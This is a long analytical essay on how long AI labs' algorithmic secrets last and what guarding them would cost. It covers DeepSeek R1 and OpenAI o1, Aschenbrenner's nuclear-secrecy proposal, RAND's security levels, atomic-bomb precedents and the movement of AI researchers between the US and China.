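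The suspicion of copying is better supported. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and American officials formally accused Chinese developers of similar copying in 2026. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had collected them through ordinary crawling and had not added them on purpose.

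That could have made the base model better, and outsiders cannot verify DeepSeek's account of its intentions. But it explains the model's reasoning ability less well. The base model's data ended in July 2024, before o1 existed, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought. DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, so that model could not have learned from o1's outputs either. After DeepSeek's training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 22 per cent, against 8 per cent for Alibaba's own chat version. The result also suggests that training in mathematics can partly make up for a model's small size.

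DeepSeek ran that test itself, but other laboratories could try the method. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes a researcher who thought the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. This means that the method works without American outputs, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used some in the later stages of R1.

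A new technique explains less of DeepSeek's success than the excitement suggested. The usual algorithm for this kind of training needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. DeepSeek's version saves memory and compute by comparing finished answers instead. But in DeepSeek's own comparison, the usual algorithm performed nearly as well once researchers tuned it carefully. The company had also already published the technique, so it was not a secret.

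The best-supported explanation is several years of competent engineering, with o1 as an example of what to aim for. That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly what the normal fall in training costs would predict, and that it was close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei ran a competing company and wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement and to stress that chips still mattered. But Meta had made a similar saving with OPT-175B, which is consistent with his claim.

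### Which assessments held up

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the most thorough official test. It compared three DeepSeek models, including R1 and the newer V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the American models led on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

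A Commerce Department body had an interest in that result. The comparison also used models available in September, some of them months newer than R1, so it doesn't show that R1 was far behind o1 in January. But it counts against the belief that DeepSeek had found a lasting way to build equally good models for much less money. Clark's early view looks more accurate. He had called the response "a bit overhyped" and expected American laboratories, with more compute, to produce significantly stronger models.

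Official estimates of the lag had shrunk in the meantime. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* in the summer of 2025 that since DeepSeek the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models. He put Nvidia about two years ahead of the Chinese chip designer Huawei. His estimate for models is consistent with the four months between o1-preview and R1, but one interval for one kind of model is weak evidence of the general lag.

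Some published measures may understate the gap. Fox Business reported Stanford figures in which the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Abiri cites a fall in the gap from nine to two per cent over 13 months and concludes that technological leads no longer last. But o1 scored 91.8 on MMLU and R1 scored 90.8, and when the leading models score near the top of a test, it can't show a large difference between them, even if one exists. On MMMU, a harder test that includes images, the American lead fell only from 13.5 to 8.1 points.

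### How long the secret lasted

OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek lasted 130 days counting from the release of o1-preview, or 14 months counting from the first reports about Q*. If Q* already used something like o1's method, OpenAI kept that method from competitors for at least ten months while it was only a rumour, and for about four more once they could see what it did. Competitors learned from the leaks only that someone at OpenAI was excited, but from o1's release they learned which approach worked, roughly how well, and that more compute would improve it.

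But secrecy may not explain all of that first period. DeepSeek finished the base model for R1 only in late 2024, and the training had not improved its smallest models. If OpenAI had published everything in November 2023, DeepSeek might still have needed most of a year to build a model good enough for the training to work. DeepSeek did see gains on a 230-billion-weight model that it had released in May 2024, so the wait could have been shorter, but probably not by the full ten months.

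When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full chain of thought, which prevented competitors from training their own models on it. DeepSeek later compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning, using two models with 32 billion weights each. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent of the 2024 AIME, while the one trained on R1's written reasoning solved 73 per cent and took far less compute to train. After January 2025, competitors could also train on R1's reasoning, because DeepSeek had released the weights and anyone could read the reasoning.

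## The proposal to guard AI ideas like nuclear secrets

In June 2024, while OpenAI was still keeping o1's training method secret, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should guard such methods at least as closely as its weapons designs. He had worked at OpenAI and had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called the ideas then being developed in American laboratories the country's most important defence secrets, and complained that the laboratories protected them no better than an ordinary start-up would.

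Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect both their models' weights and the methods behind them, but he thought protecting the methods was more urgent. GPT-4's weights, if stolen in 2024, would have been of little use a few years later. A good method can improve every later model, so a thief who took the methods for AGI early would still benefit from them when AGI arrived.

He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, or a tenth every two years. He estimated that if American laboratories kept several years of this progress to themselves, the advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also estimated that American chip export controls perhaps triple China's compute costs, so by his figures one year of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

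His more ambitious claim was that a rival without some of these ideas might be stuck however many chips it bought. Developers were running out of fresh internet text, and he thought that more chips alone would not get them past this "data wall". The laboratories were looking for methods that would, such as reinforcement learning or training on data written by models.

Aschenbrenner also thought that companies could keep such secrets. Thousands of people had access to them in 2024, but he guessed that only dozens at any laboratory needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge even though their staff could give away the firm's secrets in an hour's conversation. The comparison only partly supports his view, because an AI company sells the results of its methods, while a trading firm doesn't have to show them to anyone. Competitors learned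 from o1's release which approach to try.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Seven months later DeepSeek released R1, which used reinforcement learning, one of the approaches he had named. He was right that a Chinese developer would soon have the next important method. But DeepSeek had published its main algorithm four months before his essay appeared, and there is no public evidence that it got the rest by spying. He gave little attention to the possibility that Chinese researchers would find the same methods themselves, and his theory can't be tested if every case of catching up counts as a leak.

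### What protection would cost

In July 2026 RAND published the most detailed study of what such protection would involve, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It defines five security levels. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
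|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted disks; sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Code names; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Computers cut off from outside networks; strict travel rules |
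| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's help | Security clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and a defence contractor would recognise the third. The fourth and fifth would probably change how the whole organisation works. Even then, RAND's team says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

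The example of a fictional data specialist, Dr Chen, shows how stricter security would slow research. She wants to know how well another team's training recipe works with different mixtures of data. At level 1 she can open the other team's files. At level 3 a member of that team writes her a summary that leaves out the recipe itself, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to read the technical content, two researchers write the summary together, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to a handover point. Getting an answer could easily take days, compared with a minute in an open laboratory.

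Companies can keep model weights on a few well-guarded servers, but ideas are also on laptops, in messages and in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. An overheard phone call could have revealed the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The experts the researchers consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties.

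Those experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity, though both sides accepted that security was needed and that the loss would be large. RAND's study can't settle the disagreement because it did not measure how much they would slow research. Most of the 20 panelists worked in security, and only one is listed as specialising in AI research.

Aschenbrenner used a 10 per cent slowdown as his example and thought it was clearly worth accepting, since he would rather keep 90 per cent of American progress than have China steal all of it. A slowdown of that size sets the leader back about five weeks a year, so security lengthens the lead only if it delays rivals by more than that. If security halved the speed of research, it would have to delay rivals by more than six months for every year of work.

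Timing is also a problem. The buildings and vetting systems for level 5 can take years to set up, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some ideas give an advantage for only weeks. A government would have to start building before it knew whether it would have any ideas worth long-term protection.

### The atomic precedent

Aschenbrenner's best historical evidence is the story of graphite in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, working in New York, found that graphite would work. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish the result, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, made a measurement error and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy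 water, which was scarce, and Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their bomb project.

Not having Fermi's graphite measurement may have delayed the Germans, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the trouble with graphite to impurities, and the army still preferred heavy water because pure graphite looked too expensive. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme because it expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Fermi's measurement would hardly have changed that decision.

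Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months before. But the Americans kept racing for more than two years after Germany had effectively dropped out. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued.

American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1948 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, and three weeks later a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had made a much better estimate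 in 1944, when they warned that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years.

Espionage helped the Soviets a great deal, probably saving them about two years in building an atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was a close copy of it. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that they could have built a bomb without spies by 1951 or 1952. That is plausible, because in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

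The Soviets started from published physics, since the discovery of fission had appeared in journals. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become important enough to keep secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. In August 1945 the bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, much as GPT-3 later showed Google that scale was worth paying for. The same month, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that included which methods had worked.

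Groves had expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviets back, and for a while it did. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reportedly thought had saved a year. The Soviets then opened mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. They also had to build reactors and chemical plants, partly with prison labour. Plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs had been the main expense of the Manhattan Project, taking more than 80 per cent of its roughly $2 billion. About 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

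These savings can't simply be added up, because the Soviets needed the design, the uranium and the factories together. RAND's team similarly argues that a stolen AI training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a rival who already has those can try a new method almost at once. Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) that China had struggled to turn blueprints into commercial jets, but that its computer scientists could learn directly from other people's algorithms. On that view, the atomic case understates the value of a stolen AI idea. It also understates how easily outsiders can find the idea themselves, since a small group can test many AI methods on rented chips but can't build a plutonium reactor.

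The Manhattan Project also had to choose between secrecy and speed. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded him to allow open discussion among its scientists, who included Fuchs, because they needed one another's ideas to solve the problem in time.

### How many months a secret is worth

Aschenbrenner measured the value of secrets in compute. To turn this into a lag, suppose one laboratory has a method that cuts the compute needed for a result by a factor $g$. Suppose too that its rivals' methods improve $r$-fold each year, so that the same chips do the work of $r$ times as many. Researchers call the combined effect of chips and methods effective compute. With equal chips, the rivals catch up after $t$ years, when $r^t = g$, so

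$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

A method that saves a factor of four in compute is worth about 15 months if $r = 3$ and about 9 months if $r = 6$. A factor of four is realistic for an important secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that DeepMind's finding about the right balance between model size and training text saved a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute.

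The formula gives the most the method can be worth when both sides have the same chips. If a rival discovers the method after six months, which was Cottier's rough guess for GPT-3, this part of the lead ends then, regardless of $g$ and $r$. A rival with enough chips can also use four times as many instead of searching for the method.

Nobody knows $r$ precisely. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, and its main method gave sixfold a year. Epoch AI's review of such estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when later stages of training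 are included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, got the highest figures. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The middle estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

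| Estimate | $r$ | Value of a fourfold saving | Value of a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 22 months | 74 months |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 15 months | 50 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 9 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 7 months | 24 months |
| MIRI | 20 | 6 months | 18 months |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure measures catching up with an ability that somebody has already reached, which is close to what a follower does. But followers can learn from the leader's outputs, so part of that speed depends on the leader. In the discussion under the full post, one commenter called MIRI's figure an overestimate, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. According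 to Epoch AI, correcting for this might reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

A larger problem for sceptics of secrecy is that $r$ should be the rate at which rivals improve without the secrets, but most of the evidence comes from years when laboratories published a lot. If the leaders now make most of the discoveries and publish few of them, followers will improve more slowly than these figures suggest, and each secret will last longer.

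Even so, the table shows how large a lead Aschenbrenner's upper figure implies. At his own rate of progress, an advantage of 10 to 100 times equals two to four years of work, so American laboratories would have to build that lead while their rivals found almost none of the same methods. One stolen recipe is unlikely to be worth that much, but a spy who could read a laboratory's internal messages for years might steal enough, because each year would bring another year of methods. Faster progress makes lasting access more valuable, even though each secret goes out of date sooner.

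### How much rests on a few ideas

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that a few breakthroughs matter far more than the rest. They took a small modern language model and undid improvements from the previous decade, such as better ways of marking word order. Most of these improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the replacement of the older LSTM design by the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

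They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They estimated that switching to an early form of the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 models. That switch and DeepMind's later correction to the balance between model size and training text together made up 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally.

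So there may be only a handful of ideas worth guarding in a decade. But Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published its correction in 2022, so their history can't show how long a secret transformer would have stayed secret. The correction does offer a little evidence about secrecy, because Buck and Anders report in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about it before DeepMind published. If so, at least three companies had a method worth nearly a factor of four before outsiders did.

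Because the gains depend on scale, a rival short of chips would benefit much less from a stolen breakthrough than the leader does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole decade's improvements come to less than a hundredfold at small amounts of compute. This weakens the argument that stolen ideas can replace hardware, but it is only partly reassuring about China's largest developers, which have enough chips to gain a good deal.

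The secrets are also hard to recognise, because a method that will be enormously valuable in a large model may look ordinary in a small one. A security officer might not know what to classify until after an expensive test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, similarly found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and check. This gives the leader some protection, because a rival may hear the idea and have no way to tell it from the many others that don't work.

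The 352-fold figure is shaky, however. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the trends to models that take many thousands of times as much compute, so a small error in the slope would change the figure a lot. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the recent progress. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks written by experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

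If progress comes mainly from data, guarding ideas like nuclear secrets may protect the wrong thing. Nobody can pass on a huge collection of carefully chosen examples in a conversation. A rival would have to steal large files, which security staff are more likely to notice, or pay for its own collection. The leader's advantage would then lie partly in its data and partly in the skill of the people who choose it.

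### How many secrets the laboratories hold

To estimate how much outsiders are missing, Buck and Anders asked how far into the future a well-connected outside researcher would have to see to gain as much as they would from a job inside a leading AI company. They estimated about two and a half months, and the company employees they asked gave similar answers. They argue that secret techniques give the companies little advantage, since open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

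That estimate is about information that helps with AI safety, so it doesn't measure the companies' technical lead. A training trick could be very valuable to a company but no use to safety researchers. Buck and Anders also concede that developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed models. If so, the open-weight models' scores overstate how good their developers' methods are.

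One reader replied that they had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that ideas moved between the companies much more easily than they reached anyone outside. The reader could not reconcile this with the good results of open-weight models, and wondered whether copying explained those results or whether the secrets didn't matter much. An anonymous impression is weak evidence, but the objection is sound because Buck and Anders can list only the secrets that came out, as with GCHQ's cryptography. Some methods leave no sign in a model's behaviour, so outsiders can't find them by using the product.

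Outsiders could still look for results that known methods can't explain, but the leading companies now seldom say how much compute they used. Ho's 2024 paper found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Hidden work might explain some of the remaining factor of about 6.5, but so could better data or errors in either estimate, which could easily explain all of it.

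The owners of a secret may not know how well they are keeping it. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train reasoning models. If that is true, OpenAI underestimated its own lead when it held the most important AI secret of 2024.

### Money for a secret programme

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its recommendations to Congress. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. These measures correspond to the Manhattan Project's factories. The recommendation did not call for the isolated laboratories and vetted researchers that Aschenbrenner had proposed.

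The commission gave no evidence that China was running such a programme, so the wartime comparison supports its case less than it intended. The Americans had built their bomb to counter a German effort that had largely stopped. The commission could fairly reply that waiting for proof is dangerous, as the Soviet test showed. But the proposal would then have to rest on an estimate of how fast China could catch up, whatever its government intended, and the commission would have to produce that estimate.

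Private investors have also paid for undisclosed methods. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said the company would build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September. In April 2025 it raised about $2 billion more, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product. People close to the company told the Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had found a "different mountain to climb" and was not using his methods from OpenAI.

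The valuation is weak evidence that Sutskever had found a breakthrough. An investor who thought the company had a 3.2 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion, and would otherwise be worth nothing, could reasonably value it at $32 billion. Investors also had a reason to back Sutskever because he had helped produce several of the field's main advances. That record suggests he is an unusually capable researcher, but it doesn't show that his new method works. Safe Superintelligence had released no model by the time of the second investment, so outsiders couldn't compare its results with anyone else's.

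## Researchers who change employer or country

The investors in Safe Superintelligence had no product to judge, so they were mostly paying for what Sutskever and his colleagues knew. A rival can gain the same kind of knowledge by hiring researchers who remember years of experiments at their previous jobs. Some observers think researchers returning from the United States are helping China catch up, while others think too few return to matter.

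### What papers leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new gas laser developed in Canada. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no laboratory got the laser working from published articles alone. Everyone who succeeded had had contact with someone who had already built one, and some failed even with that help. Collins later described a laser that failed partly because an electrical lead was too long. People with working lasers had used short leads without realising the length mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in a paper.

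AI methods are easier to copy than lasers because code can run on someone else's machine, but developers seldom publish their failures. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments a year and has ten promising ideas, of which two will work. A recruit who remembers that six of the others failed at her last employer leaves only four to test, which takes about five months. This saves the laboratory more than half a year, even if she brings no files. DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts and Meta's logbook for OPT-175B made a little of this knowledge public.

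A recruit also knows which settings worked and what to do when a model's error suddenly rises. Her judgement about what to try next is harder to pass on. In a June 2026 conversation published as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, argued that the methods had matured and that choosing the right problem was now harder. As an experienced researcher, he may be inclined to value experience, but if he is right, a stolen method is worth less than a person who knows where to apply it.

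After a researcher leaves, her general skill lasts much longer than her knowledge of particular experiments, which goes out of date quickly because she no longer hears about her former colleagues' results.

### Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu

Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that he returned to China in 2023. He founded Moonshot AI that same year. The company developed Kimi k1.5 and has raised more than a billion dollars.

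Yang can't have brought o1's method with him, because he had never worked at OpenAI and was already running Moonshot when the first reports about Q* appeared. His American training may well have made him a better judge of research, but Moonshot must have developed its reasoning model using public information, its own experiments or outside help.

Yao's inside knowledge was much more recent. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He left in September 2025, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. On 17 December Tencent named him its chief AI scientist and head of its new departments for language models and AI infrastructure. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that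 as chief AI scientist he answers directly to Tencent's president.

In April 2026 Tencent released Hy3 preview, its first flagship model since a former OpenAI researcher joined the company. It has 295 billion weights, which was small for a new flagship. OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* reports that Tencent described the model as level with the best Chinese models but behind those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

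It is hard to tell how much of this was Yao's doing, because Tencent made other changes in the same period. ITHome's *马化腾带 28 岁青年与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈* (2026) reports that the company also set up departments for AI data and computing platforms in December 2025, and that in July 2026 it merged its language team with the team working on images and other media and put Yao in charge of both. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, told shareholders in May that a year earlier the company thought it had boarded the ship, but then found that the ship leaked. He said it was now standing on board but could not yet sit down. He clearly thought things had improved, but he was describing the whole reorganisation, not just Yao's work.

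Nobody outside Tencent can say whether Yao used methods from OpenAI. His best-known idea, ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, had been public since 2022. The evidence would be stronger if an unusual method appeared in Tencent's models soon after he arrived and no published work could explain it.

Other researchers have made similar moves. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* mentions Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind who joined ByteDance in early 2025, and Hao Zhou, whom Alibaba hired from DeepMind. Both held important positions, but what they changed is just as hard to measure.

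### The American recruitment contest of 2025

American companies recruited even more aggressively from one another. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By the end of the month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had named 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI.

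Zuckerberg credited Trapit Bansal, a researcher Meta hired from OpenAI, with pioneering reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Bansal's knowledge would have been worth more before DeepSeek published its version of the method. Meta presumably wanted knowledge that wasn't in DeepSeek's paper, such as some idea of what OpenAI had tried since.

Another recruit, Jack Rae, was lead author on the Gopher paper. He had left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2022 and returned to Google the following year. He worked for three of the leading developers in about three years, which fits the impression Buck and Anders's reader had that ideas move easily between the companies.

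Meta had plenty of chips before it began hiring researchers, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. It then recruited researchers, reorganised its AI teams and raised its spending, so analysts can't tell from the quality of its later models how much the recruits contributed. At least two of the researchers it hired went back to OpenAI within weeks.

### How many leave the United States

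Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, objects that a few famous returnees do not amount to a brain drain. The main evidence for her objection is Sheehan and Zhuang's study, which began with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten were at Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed.

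The sample has only 100 people, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and a first degree is a rough guide to where someone comes from. More seriously, everyone in the sample had already chosen the United States by 2019, so the study leaves out people who never came. Conference authors also differ from laboratory staff. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors, many of whom have probably never trained a frontier model.

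An average also hides how much one person can matter. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, including Moonshot, and two others took senior positions at large technology companies. Qian is right that there was no general outflow from this group, but a country can still gain a few people who make a large difference.

Later surveys of the same conference suggest that the bigger change is in who comes to the United States at all.

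| NeurIPS conference | Share of all researchers sampled with a first degree from China | Share of those at US institutions with a first degree from China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | nearly half | 38% |
| 2025 | 51% | about 35% |

The first two rows come from the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang and in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The last row comes from The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, which covered 600 papers and almost 4,000 authors. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70 per cent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China by 2025, compared with 37 per cent in the 2019 data reported by Sheehan and Zhuang. American institutions still relied heavily on Chinese graduates because the total number of such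 researchers had grown so much.

These surveys probably make the United States look worse than it is, because they count conference papers and the leading American companies now publish less of their most important work. A researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted.

*China AI Atlas*, a newer tracker, follows Chinese-affiliated researchers through their career histories on OpenReview, a website that major AI conferences use to review papers. It counts 164 new PhDs in its 2015 group and 1,480 in its 2025 group. Most of the recent graduates have not yet had to decide whether to stay abroad or go home, so the share who have returned so far is a poor guide to how many eventually will. The tracker also misses anyone who does not publish at the three conferences it covers.

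### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

China may not need many returnees if its own universities train enough good researchers. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the DeepSeek team as "entirely educated in China". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said that nobody behind the company's V2 model had come back from overseas.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had spent time at an American one. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 had been only at Chinese institutions and 80 had some American affiliation.

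Zegart and Johnston took the original affiliations from OpenAlex, a publication database that often confuses people with the same name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 scholars in China and found that 87 had more than one identity in OpenAlex and that one entry for Zhang Zhiguo probably combined three people. AI researchers could be confused in the same way. Two named Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and later worked for leading American AI companies. In September 2025, one left OpenAI for Tencent and the other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.

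Zegart and Johnston's DeepSeek data probably includes other people with the same names as DeepSeek's researchers. The American institutions where the researchers supposedly worked or studied include Pfizer, Amgen, a children's hospital and a cancer centre. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which looked people up one by one, contradicts some of the individual histories. Zegart and Johnston record Zhenda Xie as spending eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a second American institution, but College Towns found that he took both his degrees in China. They count Peiyi Wang among those who stayed in the United States, though Wang had a doctorate from Peking University and was a core contributor to R1. They also list Liang as having moved repeatedly between the two countries, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and then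 ran a hedge fund in China.

If so, the mistakes mostly add foreign experience that DeepSeek's staff never had, and the share who never left China is probably higher than 55 per cent. OpenAlex can also miss a foreign degree that led to no paper, but that seems a smaller problem here. Merging two people's records also adds their citations together, which undermines Zegart and Johnston's finding that the authors with American experience were the most accomplished.

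College Towns found degrees for 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, all from universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, but could not trace the other six. It also found two contributors to another DeepSeek paper with foreign doctorates, one from Texas and one from Australia. Describing DeepSeek's researchers as "entirely educated in China" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

Chinese researchers can learn from an American company without leaving China. Guo Daya, one of R1's core contributors, earned his doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Analysts who looked only at his degree or counted people crossing borders would miss that connection.

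DeepSeek has kept most of its researchers. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counted 25 departures among the 391 people credited on its 27 technical papers. Liang nevertheless told investors in May 2026 that keeping the team together was his biggest challenge, and he made them agree not to poach its members. Guo had left for ByteDance, reportedly for almost 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. The R1 paper was free to read, so ByteDance must have either thought Guo could do something the paper's readers couldn't or wanted to keep him away from a competitor.

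### What companies go to court over

Lawsuits over departing staff also show what companies consider worth taking. California, where many leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there rely on trade-secret law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) lists three requirements: the information must be valuable because it is secret, the company must have made reasonable efforts to protect it, and somebody must have obtained it by improper means. Reverse-engineering a product and piecing the secret together from public sources are both legal.

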